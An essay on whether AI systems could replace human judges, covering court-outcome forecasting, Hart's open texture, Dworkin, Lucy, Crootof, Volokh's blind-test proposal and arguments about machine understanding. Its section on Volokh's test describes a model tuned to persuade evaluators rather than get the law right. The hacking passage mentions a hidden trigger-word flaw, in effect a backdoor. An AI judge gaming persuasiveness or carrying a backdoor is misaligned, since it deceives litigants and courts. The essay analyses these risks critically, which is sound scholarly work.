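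### What happens when parties get forecasts

The most direct evidence comes from a field experiment in Mexico's largest labour court, reported in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*. Sadka, Seira and Woodruff gave the parties in ongoing cases personalised predictions of the outcome. Settlement rates doubled and cases ended sooner, but only when the worker was there to receive the prediction. The researchers attribute this to conflicts of interest between workers and their private lawyers. Even a doubled settlement rate can leave most cases in court. If the rate rose from 10 to 20 per cent, for example, 80 per cent of cases would continue.

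Evidence for the wider theory is mixed. According to Klerman and Lee, a large body of research confirms that the disputes that go to trial are not a random sample. Yun-chien Chang of Taiwan's Academia Sinica and a co-author found "strongly suggestive" support for Priest and Klein's model in about half a million Taiwanese observations. The theory's most famous prediction, that plaintiffs will win about half of trials as the parties' forecasts improve, has only modest support. Nobody can test the prediction with perfect forecasts, because no disputes would then go to trial.

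Forecasts of the hardest cases have improved. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a language model on fifteen years of US Supreme Court filings, rulings and oral arguments. It correctly predicted 82 per cent of the cases in the term that began in October 2024, compared with 76 per cent for a website that pools human predictions. In most cases, its estimated chance of reversal was slightly above even, and few cases looked certain to lose. This fits the idea that clear cases drop out before reaching the Court. The Supreme Court also chooses its own cases, so bargaining between the parties is only part of the explanation.

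One of Stiglitz's findings creates a problem for the idea that law could be complete. The model predicted 90 per cent of the cases decided in June, when the court tends to release its most controversial rulings. Stiglitz suggests that these cases divide the justices along ideological and other lines that the model easily tracks. An observer could therefore predict how nine justices will vote while competent lawyers still disagree about what the law requires.

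Good forecasts could also make later ones worse. *Conflict Analytics* points out that most disputes end in negotiation and never enter the data, so predictions from precedent alone can be wrong. As more people settle, courts produce fewer rulings to train the next model on. If the law or the world then changes, forecasts based on old rulings will become less accurate, parties will start to disagree again, and some will go to trial. The number of trials might therefore stop falling at whatever level keeps the forecasts useful. Some judging would still be needed, but not necessarily by humans, since an AI judge could also supply the rulings.

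Stiglitz worries that accurate forecasts discourage claims that would almost certainly lose today but might persuade a court to change the law. He concludes that the best amount of prediction is less than the maximum, and suggests that courts could limit it by releasing less data. For example, they might wait longer to announce which judges will hear a case, or leave opinions unsigned.

### Law that learns from new cases

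Deakin and Markou raise a deeper version of this worry by denying that a record of past decisions contains everything a court does. They regard law as a social institution that learns. Markou's 2026 paper restates their argument in machine-learning terms. Appeals and repeated lawsuits correct errors by looking backwards, much as a neural network adjusts after each mistake, and a statistical model can imitate this. Courts also extend old concepts to facts that nobody had in mind, which Deakin and Markou call "forward-propagation". (In machine learning, the term normally means running an input through a network.) When a court decides that a text message is "written", it both applies the old category and changes it.

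Markou adds, citing Reuben Binns, that an appeal court can overturn a line of precedents with one ruling, whereas a statistical model treats that ruling as one more example, which ten thousand older examples may outweigh.

This problem is serious for D'Amato's regression and similar models, but much less so for a language model. Users can give a language model the new ruling and tell it that the ruling is binding. It can also apply "written" to text messages without having met the question before, and draft reasons for either answer. Machines can therefore do more of this work than they could in 2020. The objection still raises two questions about novel facts and the open texture of legal words, namely whether someone must choose between two reasonable extensions of a word, and who may do so.

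In their book, Aidid and Alarie reply to this group of critics, which also includes Frank Pasquale and Mireille Hildebrandt. By Markou's account, they accuse the critics of defending complexity for its own sake, in a way that flatters lawyers and treats ordinary people as bit-players. They say that if legal reasoning is a kind of experiment, it is performed on litigants' life, liberty or property. They cite studies of US federal courts in which human reasoning produced predictable injustices, particularly for women and people of colour. They also argue that a computer would work from established rules and established facts, just as a lawyer does.

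The reply about injustice is strong, and Markou accepts that existing courts are slow, expensive and hardest on people with the least money. But the reply shows that courts need improving, which could be true even if law will never be complete. The reply about shared materials assumes too much, because the parties disagree about the facts in the deposit case and about the rule in the text-message case, and it is a court's job to establish both.

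### Whether complete law would still restrain the state

Weber (2020), in *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, assumes for the sake of argument that there will be constantly updated software that can determine how the law applies to anyone in any circumstances. The only way to get an answer is to run the software, and nobody can follow its inner workings. He calls this "law on autopilot".

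Weber then distinguishes two reasons to want predictable law. In its weak form, which he traces to Thomas Hobbes, predictability lets people plan, and the software would help them do this very well. In its strong form, which he traces to John Locke, predictability restrains arbitrary government, because people can understand the rules, demand reasons and contest them. A driver whose dashboard shows a limit of 42 while the car beside her is allowed 60 can plan her journey, but she cannot tell whether the state has treated her fairly. Weber also fears for the principle that the law applies to everyone alike. If software treats each person as a unique collection of data points, the idea of rights that everyone shares may make little sense.

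In Markou's account, Aidid and Alarie answer that Weber is defending something that does not exist. Citizens, jurors and even lawyers struggle to find out what the law is. The law also already treats people differently, through tax rules and standards of care, and those who claim to speak for the whole community have often ignored some of its groups.

Their answer works better against the weak form of predictability than the strong one. Few tenants know the deposit statute, but a tenant who loses can ask the judge why and appeal if the reasons are bad. But Weber's objection depends on the software being opaque. A legislature could publish the speed-limit formula above, and any driver could check her own number. It is still fair to assume opacity in Alarie's original proposal, since he expected a system that no one would fully understand. The objection gives people a reason to refuse complete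 law, but it doesn't show that complete law is impossible. Kieffaber treats predictability as a reason to want a machine judge.

### Where the discretion goes

Markou's own criticism, made in 2026, is that when judges no longer exercise discretion, it moves into the choice of training data, the features a system measures, the thresholds it applies and the handling of exceptions. In the speed-limit example, the legislature valued an hour of a driver's time at $30. Had it chosen $20, the experienced driver's limit on a dry road would have been 54 km/h instead of 60. Somebody also has to decide how much a pedestrian's life counts in the cost of crashes, and whether a man driving his wife to hospital may exceed the limit. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha similarly said, in a conversation with Aidid reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Automated decision-making in courts of law*, that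 turning law into code involves choices about values and that judges don't make those choices.

Markou thinks this would make unequal access to justice worse. A tenant can sue, even if it is expensive, but she has no say in the procurement meetings and contracts through which officials and software companies settle the design. A legislature could open some of these choices to public debate, as it does with tax rates, but that would be harder for the thousands of smaller choices about data and exceptions.

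Markou also claims, more radically, that the result would no longer be law. He relies on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who distinguished expectations that people revise when they fail, such as a weather forecast, from those they keep, such as the expectation that others will not steal. People treat a theft as a breach of that norm, not a reason to abandon it. Courts keep such norms steady but let them change slowly through argument, reasons, appeals and delay, which Markou calls "structured friction". A system that continually updates its commands could lose Luhmann's distinction. If most drivers ignored the speed limit on a certain bend, for example, the software might simply raise it. But the legislature could forbid such updates, so the danger comes more from some designs than from completeness itself. People who benefit from a fast decision, such as a tenant who gets her deposit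 back within a day, may also not care much whether the process counts as law.

The claim that discretion moves is harder to rebut. Even if every courtroom closed, people would have chosen the goals, the data and the exceptions, so every result would still involve some human judgment. But those people would decide for millions of strangers at once, perhaps years in advance, and would never hear from the driver or the tenant. The human share could be zero if it counts only decisions that someone makes about a particular case.

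## Whether new cases, disputed facts and changing law will always need a human

People could choose all the goals, data and exceptions of a legal system and still leave every individual case to a machine. Anyone who thinks this is impossible needs a reason why some cases will always come back to a human judge. The usual argument has three premises:

1. No set of rules, however detailed, settles every future case.
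2. A case that the rules leave unsettled needs judgment, meaning a reasoned choice that the rules do not dictate.
3. Only a human can supply that judgment.

If all three premises are true and unsettled disputes keep reaching the courts, the human share may become very small but cannot reach zero. The first two have good support. The third does not follow from them, because in principle anything that can weigh reasons could make a choice that the rules leave open. It needs a separate argument, which defenders of human judges have looked for in novel cases, factual disputes and the way law changes.

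### Why rules run out

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, H.L.A. Hart considered a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, buses and motorcycles, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car, which share some features with the plain cases and lack others. Hart called this uncertainty "open texture" and thought all general language has it.

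Hart said we face choices that the rules have not settled "because we are men, not gods", and he pointed to two human limitations. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, and so their aims are partly undecided. When the park authority banned vehicles, it chose quiet over cars, but nobody had asked whether quiet also mattered more than the pleasure children take in toy cars. Someone must decide that when the first toy car arrives.

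The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* describes a real dispute of this kind, *Garner v Burr* (1951). Lawrence Burr put iron wheels on his chicken coop and towed it down a road behind his tractor. A British statute made it an offence to use a vehicle on a road without pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they thought a chicken coop was not a vehicle. The appeal court disagreed, because Parliament had wanted to protect road surfaces and iron wheels could damage them. The courts differed over how far to stretch a criminal statute to serve its purpose, and more information about the coop would not have settled that.

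Adding rules for interpreting the rules does not remove all doubt, because each new rule contains general words that may themselves need interpreting. Suppose the park authority defines a vehicle as anything with wheels that carries a person. That bans the toy car, but it also bans wheelchairs and prams. The authority then exempts medical aids, and the park keeper has to decide whether that covers an electric scooter that a doctor recommended for a bad knee. If the authority tells him to follow the purpose of the ban when in doubt, he has to ask whether the purpose was quiet or safety. Hart concluded that rules of interpretation "cannot, any more than other rules, provide for their own interpretation". Not every case is doubtful, however, because the regress stops wherever people agree on how to apply a word without consulting a further rule, as they do with buses.

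The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller doubted even some of the plain cases. He asked what Hart would say if local patriots wanted to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park. A truck is a vehicle, but a memorial hardly seems to be what the ban was for. But Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, argues that Hart was mistaken to think law necessarily has an open texture beyond that of its language. If Schauer is right, a legal system could choose to apply the ban to the memorial without considering the ban's purpose, and its rules would settle more cases. The toy car would still be doubtful, because it is unclear whether the word "vehicle" covers it.

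Even a numerical rule leaves choices to whoever applies it. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, describes an experiment in which groups of programmers automated the enforcement of New York speed limits. For the same driving scenario, software written to follow the letter of the law issued 498 tickets on average, while software written to follow its intent issued 1.5. Results within the letter-of-the-law group also varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 453 tickets. The programmers had to decide whether to punish tiny excesses, how much sensor error to allow, and whether several violations close together counted as one.

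A computer could settle every case in advance, though crudely. D'Amato's program would give any set of facts a score, and a legislature could make that score the law. The toy car would then have a fixed legal status before anyone had built one, but nobody would have considered whether that status made sense. Hart thought that freezing the meaning of a rule settles questions "in advance, but also in the dark". The first premise is therefore true only if it is qualified to say that no set of rules settles every future case in a way that its makers have considered and would accept.

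Better forecasting would not remove the qualification. A model could list a million possible visitors to the park, and the authority would then know far more about what might turn up. But it would still have to decide what it wanted in each case, or rely on the model's guesses.

### Hercules and the right answer

Dworkin thought that the law already answers hard cases. He illustrated this with an imaginary judge, Hercules, who has superhuman learning and patience and works out a theory of the entire legal system before deciding a case. According to *Algorithms and adjudication* (Lucy, 2023), Dworkin wanted judges to test whether a decision fits the existing statutes and precedents and whether it shows the community's institutions in the best moral and political light.

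Dworkin often used the example of *Riggs v Palmer* (1889), in which a grandson murdered his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance under the will. New York law gave effect to valid wills, but it also accepted that nobody may profit from his own wrong. The court refused the grandson his inheritance. Hart's general view of unsettled cases implies that judges in this position have to choose, whereas Dworkin's view is that Hercules would find that the law, properly understood, already settled the case.

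Dworkin's theory gives little reason to think that judges must be human. Hercules is not human, and a machine that can search every statute and precedent is more like him in at least that respect than any human judge is. But nobody could easily tell whether the machine had found the right answer. Dworkin accepted that the test of fit almost never leaves only one candidate, and that a judge's own moral and political convictions then affect the choice. If a machine and a judge disagreed about *Riggs*, no neutral procedure would show which of them had reasoned like Hercules. So hard cases also require judgment under Dworkin's theory, either to find the right answer or to defend a belief about what it is.

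### Lucy's question

Lucy adapts the American lawyer Jerome Frank's 1931 question, whether judges are human, to ask whether human judges are necessary. His opponents, whom he calls technological evangelists, include Alarie, Casey and Niblett. He says they claim that technology can make law certain, that certain law makes adjudication unnecessary, and that algorithms can remove the bias that pervades human judging.

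Lucy replies that appeal courts exist largely because the law leaves some questions unanswered even when everyone agrees on the facts. He distinguishes four kinds of hard case.

| What makes the case hard | Example | Question for the court |
|---|---|---|
| It is unclear whether any existing rule applies. | *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) | Does a manufacturer owe a duty of care to the person who finally uses its product? |
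| Two accepted rules conflict. | *Riggs v Palmer* (1889) | Does a valid will take effect if the heir murdered the person who made it? |
| Lawyers accept a rule but dispute its meaning. | *R v Woollin* (1999) | What counts as "intention" in the law of murder? |
| The available answers are morally troubling. | *Re A (conjoined twins)* (2000) | May surgeons separate twins if the operation will kill one of them? |

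Easy cases can also become hard. In 1951 the English Court of Appeal held in *Candler v Crane, Christmas & Co.* that, without a contract, someone who carelessly made a false statement owed no duty to a person who lost money by relying on it. Lawyers treated the point as settled for about a decade. In 1963 the House of Lords reached the opposite conclusion in *Hedley Byrne v Heller*. A program that correctly labelled such claims hopeless in 1955 would have been wrong eight years later, even though Parliament had not changed the rule.

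Lucy concludes that removing all uncertainty would replace law and adjudication with something else, and he calls the proposal "game-ending". His examples are good evidence that unsettled cases keep arising and that deciding them takes judgment, but weaker evidence that the judge must be human. An AI judge that heard *Donoghue*, weighed the arguments and recognised a new duty would be doing much of what Lucy describes.

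He doubts that this would be adjudication, mainly because judges publish their reasons, whereas neural networks, he wrote in 2023, did not publicly state their reasons or reach results in a way anyone could follow. Language models now write reasons at whatever length a court wants, which narrows his objection. People can read and criticise those reasons, but may still doubt that they explain the result.

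Lucy also presents the uncertainty as fairly modest. Appeal judges usually have only two options, and he notes that dissents in the highest common-law courts are relatively few. Even if a human had to decide every case of this kind, the minimum share of cases needing a human could still be very small.

Caputo (2026) gives a more direct reason to doubt that the judgment must be human, arguing in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that judges and language models work in similar ways. A judge extends the patterns in earlier cases to a new dispute, much as a model extends the patterns in its training data to a new request. When several extensions fit equally well, a judge turns to considerations such as justice or policy. Researchers in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems follow human values, likewise train models to follow principles when the most probable answer would be harmful. One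 method, Constitutional AI, uses a written list of principles, including some from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

The comparison shows how a machine could make a choice that neither the rules nor its past examples dictate, but not that the choice would be good. Caputo asks whose values should guide it. The same question arises when a government appoints a judge, but a hundred judges usually hold a range of values, whereas a hundred copies of one model would tend to share the same ones. This is a reason to use several different models or keep some human judges, but it does not show that machines couldn't do the work.

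### Who decides whether a witness is lying

Most trials are about disputed facts rather than the meaning of a word like "vehicle". The jury in D'Amato's model would return a special verdict, which is a list of findings rather than a decision for one side. A party might know before trial that she had to prove thirty-five facts and disprove fifteen others, so the only uncertainty would be whether she could do it. D'Amato gave the computer a small part in this stage, because a machine programmed with the rules of evidence could help decide what the jury should hear.

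Language models can now, in 2026, read thousands of pages of evidence, put events in order and list where a witness contradicts a document or an earlier statement. They can also question a witness in writing and adapt their questions to the answers. A 2017 essay in Sacramento Lawyer described an imagined AI "jury" that would never miss evidence through fatigue or boredom, and that programmers could make blind to race. The first advantage is now easy to believe, but blindness to race is harder to secure because a model can infer race from an address or a way of speaking.

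In laboratory studies, people who try to spot lies by watching a stranger do only slightly better than chance. Chief Justice Roberts thought a shaking hand could matter in judging credibility, but a nervous witness may be lying or just afraid of courtrooms. Judges probably do better when they compare a story with the other evidence, and machines are well suited to that task.

In the deposit case, suppose a decider starts with even odds on whether the stain was there when the tenant moved in. The tenant's undated photograph is twice as likely to exist if she is telling the truth, and the landlord's invoice is three times as likely to exist if he is. The odds are now 2 to 3, or a 40 per cent chance that the tenant is right. The decider then checks the cleaner's records and finds no record of the job on the invoice, which is six times as likely if the landlord is lying. The odds become 4 to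 1 in her favour, or 80 per cent. Civil courts generally ask only which account is more probable, so she would win on this point.

The arithmetic is easy, but the numbers are hard to choose. Someone has to judge how often an honest landlord's invoice would not match the cleaner's books. A human judge relies on experience, and a machine would rely on what it had learned from text and past cases. If the evidence leaves the two accounts equally likely, the burden of proof decides who loses. The law therefore never requires a fact-finder to be certain what happened, and it already tolerates a good deal of human error.

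Two problems make it hard to show that a machine finds facts better than a judge. Courts rarely learn later who was lying, so there are few reliable answers to test either against. And much of the research on machine prediction begins after a court has decided the facts. Lucy discusses a study by Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues in which a model predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with 79 per cent accuracy. The model worked from the court's published account of the facts, not the parties' filings. A judge who writes that account already knows who won and may have described the facts to suit the result.

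AI also makes photographs and invoices easier to forge, so courts may need to rely more on people who can testify about where a document came from. But needing human witnesses does not mean that the judge must also be human.

Juries also decide what counts as reasonable care, which takes more than knowing what happened. This is another case of open texture, where a machine would have to make a choice that the rules leave open. In the United States, the Constitution preserves a right to a jury in many cases, which is a strong practical obstacle to replacing jurors. But that right reflects a decision about who should judge, and it would stand even if machines became excellent at finding facts.

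### Whether the law would freeze

Hart's toy car concerns a gap in the law, but sometimes the law is clear and unjust, and a court has to decide whether to abandon it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, warned in Axios' *Can judging be automated?* that an algorithm could have produced the US Supreme Court's decisions in *Dred Scott* and *Korematsu*, but would not have known decades later that it had misjudged. *Dred Scott* (1857) denied that Black Americans could be citizens, and *Korematsu* (1944) upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Ian Kerr of the University of Ottawa argued in the same article that a machine can learn from its data what is, but not what ought to be.

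Human judges did not correct these decisions quickly either. A civil war and constitutional amendments undid *Dred Scott*, and the Supreme Court did not repudiate *Korematsu* until 2018. To compare judges with machines fairly, we would need to know whether machines would be slower to correct such decisions.

Crootof warns of technological-legal lock-in, in which software that applies the law could become hard to change. Once officials translate a law and its procedures into software, other systems, budgets and contracts come to depend on it, and companies and agencies that benefit from it lobby to keep it. The public does not see the choices inside the code, and people who work with the system come to regard its results as natural. A model trained on old decisions also keeps reproducing old attitudes unless somebody pays to retrain it, whereas human judges keep learning from the world around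 them and are eventually replaced by younger ones.

Keeping a human in the process may not prevent lock-in. Crootof points out that courts would normally ask the human to correct exceptional cases. When social attitudes change, however, unfair results become routine. The judge may also trust the machine too much or have lost the skill to decide without it. This weakens lock-in as an argument for human judges. If the law can stop adapting even with a judge in charge, the system needs regular retraining and a way to challenge settled rules, whether or not a human hears the challenge.

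Some freezing of the law may even be desirable. Crootof compares it to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast, since a society may want to stop itself from removing certain protections when its mood changes. But lawmakers who do this also bind people who had no vote, and Crootof worries that in practice profit-seeking companies often decide what to lock in.

D'Amato responded to the concern that precedents would freeze by saying that a legislature could change the law, which he thought might even be fairer. A legislature normally changes the law for the future, whereas a court that changes a rule does so at the expense of a party who relied on the old one. He discussed *Wilcox v Wilcox* (1965), in which Wisconsin's highest court abandoned a long line of precedents. The parties were all from Wisconsin, but their car accident happened in Nebraska, where the law would probably have stopped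 an injured passenger from suing the driver. The court applied Wisconsin law instead. D'Amato's program would not have made that ruling, though it could have included it once the court had made it. He suggested that the ruling may have been unfair to the insurer, which might have based its premiums on the old rule, and that legislators could have changed the rule if they cared enough.

That reply works well for choice of law, where most people just want a clear rule. It works badly when the people a rule harms are unpopular or cannot vote, because legislators then have little reason to help them. Legislatures also have limited time, and many bad precedents affect too few people for legislators to take them up.

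The other reply is that machines are no longer limited to extending old results. Language models can now argue from analogy, criticise a precedent and draft an opinion that overrules it, although in 2019 Crootof doubted that a program could master analogical reasoning. The models' training text includes dissents, legal scholarship and moral philosophy as well as majority rulings. Lord Denning's dissent in *Candler* made the case for the new duty twelve years before the House of Lords accepted it, so a model trained only on material from before 1963 could have found the argument.

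But it might not have adopted the argument. In *Judge AI* (2026), a language model followed the law more accurately than a group of human judges who decided cases under nearly the same conditions. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) found that the newest reasoning models complied with the law most closely of all. If this pattern holds, more capable models may be less inclined to depart from a bad precedent. However, a model that follows precedent when asked to apply the law might still overrule one if it had that power. A court could tell the model that it has the power and when to use it.

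Models can also change too abruptly. Crootof notes that Volokh proposed replacing AI judges every three years to keep up with public attitudes. A bench of human judges changes a few members at a time, and a court that overrules a precedent usually explains why. A new model could change thousands of results overnight without anyone arguing for the change. A court could guard against this by running the old and new models on the same cases and publishing the differences, but someone would then have to decide which differences to accept. According to Axios, even Volokh accepted that courts might still need people for cases that require new law.

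*Silicon Formalism* raises the question of whether developers should train AI judges to obey the formal law or the "law in action", which includes the departures that human judges make for moral and practical reasons. In the House of Lords in 1963, an AI judge trained to obey the formal law would probably have followed *Candler*. One trained to obey the law in action might have recognised the new duty, but it might also have abandoned other precedents that should have been kept.

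## Whether a judge must have a human mind

Suppose an AI judge had decided *Hedley Byrne* in 1963, recognised the new duty and given the same reasons as the House of Lords. Some people would still deny that it had judged the case, because they think judging requires a human mind. Volokh argues against them at length, imagining the machine first in a modest job and then in progressively more senior ones.

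### From interpreter to judge

The first job Volokh considers giving a machine is courtroom interpreting. Human interpreters make mistakes too, and he cites a study of medical appointments in which even professionals had an error rate of 25 per cent. If software's mistakes are no more frequent or serious than theirs, he sees no good reason for a court to refuse it.

Volokh next imagines the machine as a lawyer who writes briefs, the written arguments that each side gives the court. A company could ask ten lawyers for ten briefs each, have the software write on the same issues, and pay ten retired judges to say which briefs persuade them most, without telling them who wrote what. Volokh calls this the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. To pass, the software only has to match the average of the people who would otherwise do the work,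 though Volokh often speaks of it winning. John Henry beat the drill, but it still replaced men like him because the railway could not hire a whole team as strong as he was.

Next, the software drafts opinions for a judge, who at first tells it which side should win. A more advanced version writes the best opinion it can for every possible result, estimates which one would persuade readers most, and recommends that result. If judges almost never need to change these drafts, and the software passes a blind test against human judges, Volokh would let it decide cases itself. He compares this to a law firm that makes an associate a partner and then relies on that one overall assessment instead of checking each piece of work. He also sees an advantage in removing the supervising judge, who might favour a friend or a campaign donor. Businesses could try AI judges first in private arbitration, but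 he thinks the United States would have to amend its federal and state constitutions before most courts could use them.

### Persuasion instead of correctness

The evaluators choose the opinion they find most persuasive, because experts often disagree about which answer is correct. Volokh adds that an evaluator who finds an opinion persuasive has, by definition, come to believe its result is right. He asks how she could then say that the machine is bad at judging.

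She could say so if she later realised that the opinion had misled her. Suppose an opinion's persuasiveness is its legal merit plus the skill of its writing. In the deposit case, the law favours the tenant by 7 points to 6. But the machine's best opinion for the landlord earns 3 points for writing and its best opinion for the tenant earns only 1, so the landlord's opinion scores 9 to the tenant's 8 and the machine rules for the landlord. Well-written briefs also sway human judges. But this machine would choose whichever result had the higher-scoring opinion, and developers who kept tuning it to score well might be teaching it to sway readers instead of getting the law right.

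Volokh replies that retired judges have spent decades resisting skilled advocates. Their experience is reassuring, but those advocates usually had opponents who pointed out their tricks. The organisers of a test could give evaluators similar help by showing them the best opinion for each side and planting legal errors in some opinions to see whether they notice. The test would then partly measure correctness. Volokh already proposes something like this for findings of fact. The machine and several human judges would watch recorded testimony in cases where the organisers know who lied, and the organisers would score their accuracy.

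Volokh's main practical worry is hacking. One program might decide every case in a country, so someone could gain far more by controlling it than by bribing a single judge. The program might also have a hidden flaw that makes it rule for anyone who uses certain words. If the government published the program, campaign groups could check it for racial bias, but a rich litigant could try thousands of versions of its story until it found one that won. Volokh thinks these risks are serious but do not rule out AI judges.

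He is also cautious about cases that develop the law, because a judge who makes a new rule has to predict how people will react to it. Evaluators cannot see the future either, so a machine might pass the test because its mistaken predictions matched theirs. Volokh would still use the test, because he knows of no better one. For disputes about a society's most important values, such as abortion, he suggests that people could set up a human council to review the AI court's decisions, with members chosen for wisdom and moral qualities instead of legal skill. The machine would then do about 90 per cent of a chief justice's job, and people would keep the rest only because they had chosen to.

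### Three complaints about a machine's ruling

Suppose a machine that has passed Volokh's test rejects the tenant's claim for her deposit. She might complain that it overlooked a contradiction in the cleaner's records and reasons too badly to be a judge. She might say that it doesn't understand what a deposit is, even if it writes sensibly about one. Or she might say that nothing should have power over her money if it has never needed money and nobody can punish it for a careless ruling.

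People often treat these complaints as one, and there was little need to separate them when computers could barely process a sentence. Better models weaken the complaint about reasoning because they make fewer mistakes. They do much less to answer the complaint about understanding, which would apply even to a machine that always wrote the right thing. The complaint about suffering and punishment is unaffected, because it concerns who has the right to judge, and a being can judge well without having that right.

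### Whether machines reason well enough

In *Machine Intelligence and Legal Reasoning*, an early reply to D'Amato, Smith (1998) combined the complaints about reasoning and understanding. He said the question of whether computers can or should replace judges rested on "two common delusions" about intelligence. Smith, who ran a research project on AI and law at the University of British Columbia, objected to the usual idea of what a computer could be, not to using computers in law.

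Smith named one delusion after the philosopher Leibniz, who hoped to express all human thought in a precise universal language and settle disputes by calculation. He answered that people often do better with imprecision. Parents could work out the best bedtime for an eight-year-old every night from what the child had done that day, but it is easier to set it at nine o'clock and make an exception when a grandparent visits. The law uses terms such as "reasonable doubt" and "good faith" because greater precision would usually take more effort than it is worth. The same facts can also fit several legal categories. In one Canadian case, a hospital wrongfully posted information that a nurse had had an infectious disease. The disease was hepatitis, but people assumed it was AIDS. Her lawyer could have called this negligence, breach of contract, defamation or invasion of privacy, and the facts alone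 did not determine which.

This objection is strong against D'Amato's program but weak against a language model, which works with vague words as they stand and could draft all four of the nurse's claims. When Smith wrote, no computer could handle language as well as a two-year-old. A modern model's arithmetic is exact, but the model can still use "reasonable" as loosely as lawyers do.

The other delusion, which Smith named after Descartes, is that a mind can exist without a human body. He relied on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who described patients with damage to the emotional parts of the brain. They could work out the best plan but not act on it. Smith concluded that human intelligence needs emotion. But a program needs no motivation to produce a ruling, because it produces one whenever somebody runs it. Damasio's patients are therefore evidence about human brains, and they do not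 show that every possible judge must have feelings.

### Whether a machine must understand its reasons

The philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument that computers do not understand, and Avery (2026) applies it to law in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People pass in notes in Chinese, and the person uses the rulebook to work out which characters to send back. The answers look like a native speaker's, but the person understands none of them. Searle thought a computer was in the same position, because it handles symbols by their form without knowing what they mean.

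Building a better model cannot refute this argument, because the argument already assumes that the room's answers are perfect. Critics have long replied that the person and the rulebook together might understand Chinese even though the person alone does not. The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further and suggested that human consciousness is a kind of illusion produced by the brain's processing. If so, people may differ less from machines than they think. Avery answers that people at least treat reasons as their own and accept blame, which AI systems do not claim to do.

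The tenant may wonder what practical difference a machine's understanding would make. If a machine that does not understand deposits is likely to make mistakes in unusual cases, her complaint is about its reasoning, and she can test that. Volokh makes a similar point with two imaginary AI judges. Hal applies legal rules, while Robby generates millions of possible opinions and compares each with the precedents. If evaluators find that Robby's opinions follow the law more closely, Volokh sees no reason to prefer Hal.

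Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues, without relying on Searle, that there is such a reason. He grants that a machine might be conscious, understand every word and write exactly what a good human judge would have written. He objects to how it reached the result. He imagines a Martian who knows the position of every particle and calculates what ink the judge would have put on the page, and a "syntax monster" that works out the same page from patterns in other texts. Both order Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why he should pay, the Martian can honestly mention only particles, and the monster only patterns. The written ruling may contain excellent reasons, but they did not lead to the decision.

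Ebrahimi Afrouzi would let the monster replace an economist who forecasts the market, because a forecast, unlike a ruling, does not have to be justified to anyone. He thinks adding a good justification after a ruling is not enough. In many cases several results are defensible, and the court's choice is right partly because it was reached by a fair process of weighing reasons. If a human judge reviewed each machine ruling thoroughly enough to supply that process, she would be deciding the case again and would not need the machine. He accepts that this conclusion would give lawyers grounds to challenge the automated payment orders that some courts already issue.

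Ebrahimi Afrouzi sets a very low standard for human judges. Someone who applies a rule mechanically meets it, and so does a tyrant who decides on a whim, because a whim is at least an attempt to answer the question "why?". He means this only as a minimum. But most tenants would rather have a machine that gets the statute right than a tyrant, so the minimum alone is a poor reason to prefer a human. Juries are another difficulty, since they give no reasons and jurors may vote the same way for different reasons. He calls this objection powerful and says he may have to limit his argument to trials without juries.

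Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument depends most heavily on his claim that AI only predicts, from correlations, what people would say or approve. But developers now train some models partly by rewarding answers that pass a check, such as programs that run correctly, so the aim is not always to match what a person would have written. He could reply that this training still produces only correlations. Yet when critics point out that human decisions come from brain cells, which are not reasons either, he says that human reasoning takes place at a higher level than the cells. A defender of AI judges can say the same about the correlations inside a model. Ebrahimi Afrouzi rejects the comparison because he thinks algorithms are nothing more than the activity of their circuits, whereas conscious reasoning is more than the activity of the brain. His argument was supposed to work even if machines were conscious,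 but here it seems to rely on a special feature of human consciousness.

A tester can check whether a rule affects a machine's decision by changing only the rule. Suppose the landlord sent his list of deductions on day 20, and the machine finds that he met the 30-day limit. The tester then changes the limit to 14 days. If the machine now finds that he was late, but does not change its answer when only the tenant's name changes, then the rule helped to produce the result. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could call this another correlation, but he would then have to explain what more a human judge does when she follows a rule. As models get better at such tests, it is harder to argue that legal rules play no part in their rulings. The tests cannot show whether a model is conscious.

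### Whether perfect imitation would be law

Avery also assumes that the machine gets everything right. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher David Chalmers, who used the term "hard problem" for the question of why there is any conscious experience at all. Avery counts errors, bias and secrecy as "easy" problems of AI in law because people can imagine what a solution would look like, even if it may take decades. The hard problem is whether a ruling by a perfect imitation of a judge would have the authority of law. Most people accept a correct sum from a calculator, but Avery suggests that law may be different because the way people make it may be part of what it is.

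He compares two apples that look, feel and taste the same. If only one strikes you as food worth keeping, you might conclude that the other is not really an apple. In his survey experiments, people gave an identical ruling less moral authority if AI had drafted it.

The comparison is not very convincing, because the observer may be mistaken. Someone who wrongly believes that an apple is wax will not want to eat it. The surveys measure whether people believe a ruling has authority, and a court could have the right to be obeyed even if many people doubted it. Such beliefs can also change quickly. Volokh points out that Americans' approval of in vitro fertilisation rose from 26 per cent in a 1969 poll to 60 per cent by 1978, while disapproval fell from 62 to 28 per cent. Avery acknowledges that the studies are few and their samples modest, and he leaves the hard problem open.

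Avery's example of a hearing is more persuasive. A woman goes to a small-claims court to contest a fine. A machine could process her statement and apply the rules perfectly, but Avery thinks a hearing also promises that a person will listen to her, explain how they dealt with her arguments and take responsibility for the decision. If the law owes her that, no improvement in the machine will provide it. But the law may not owe her this in every case. Courts already decide many minor matters on paper, and some litigants might prefer a detailed written answer from a machine to a short hearing before a tired judge.

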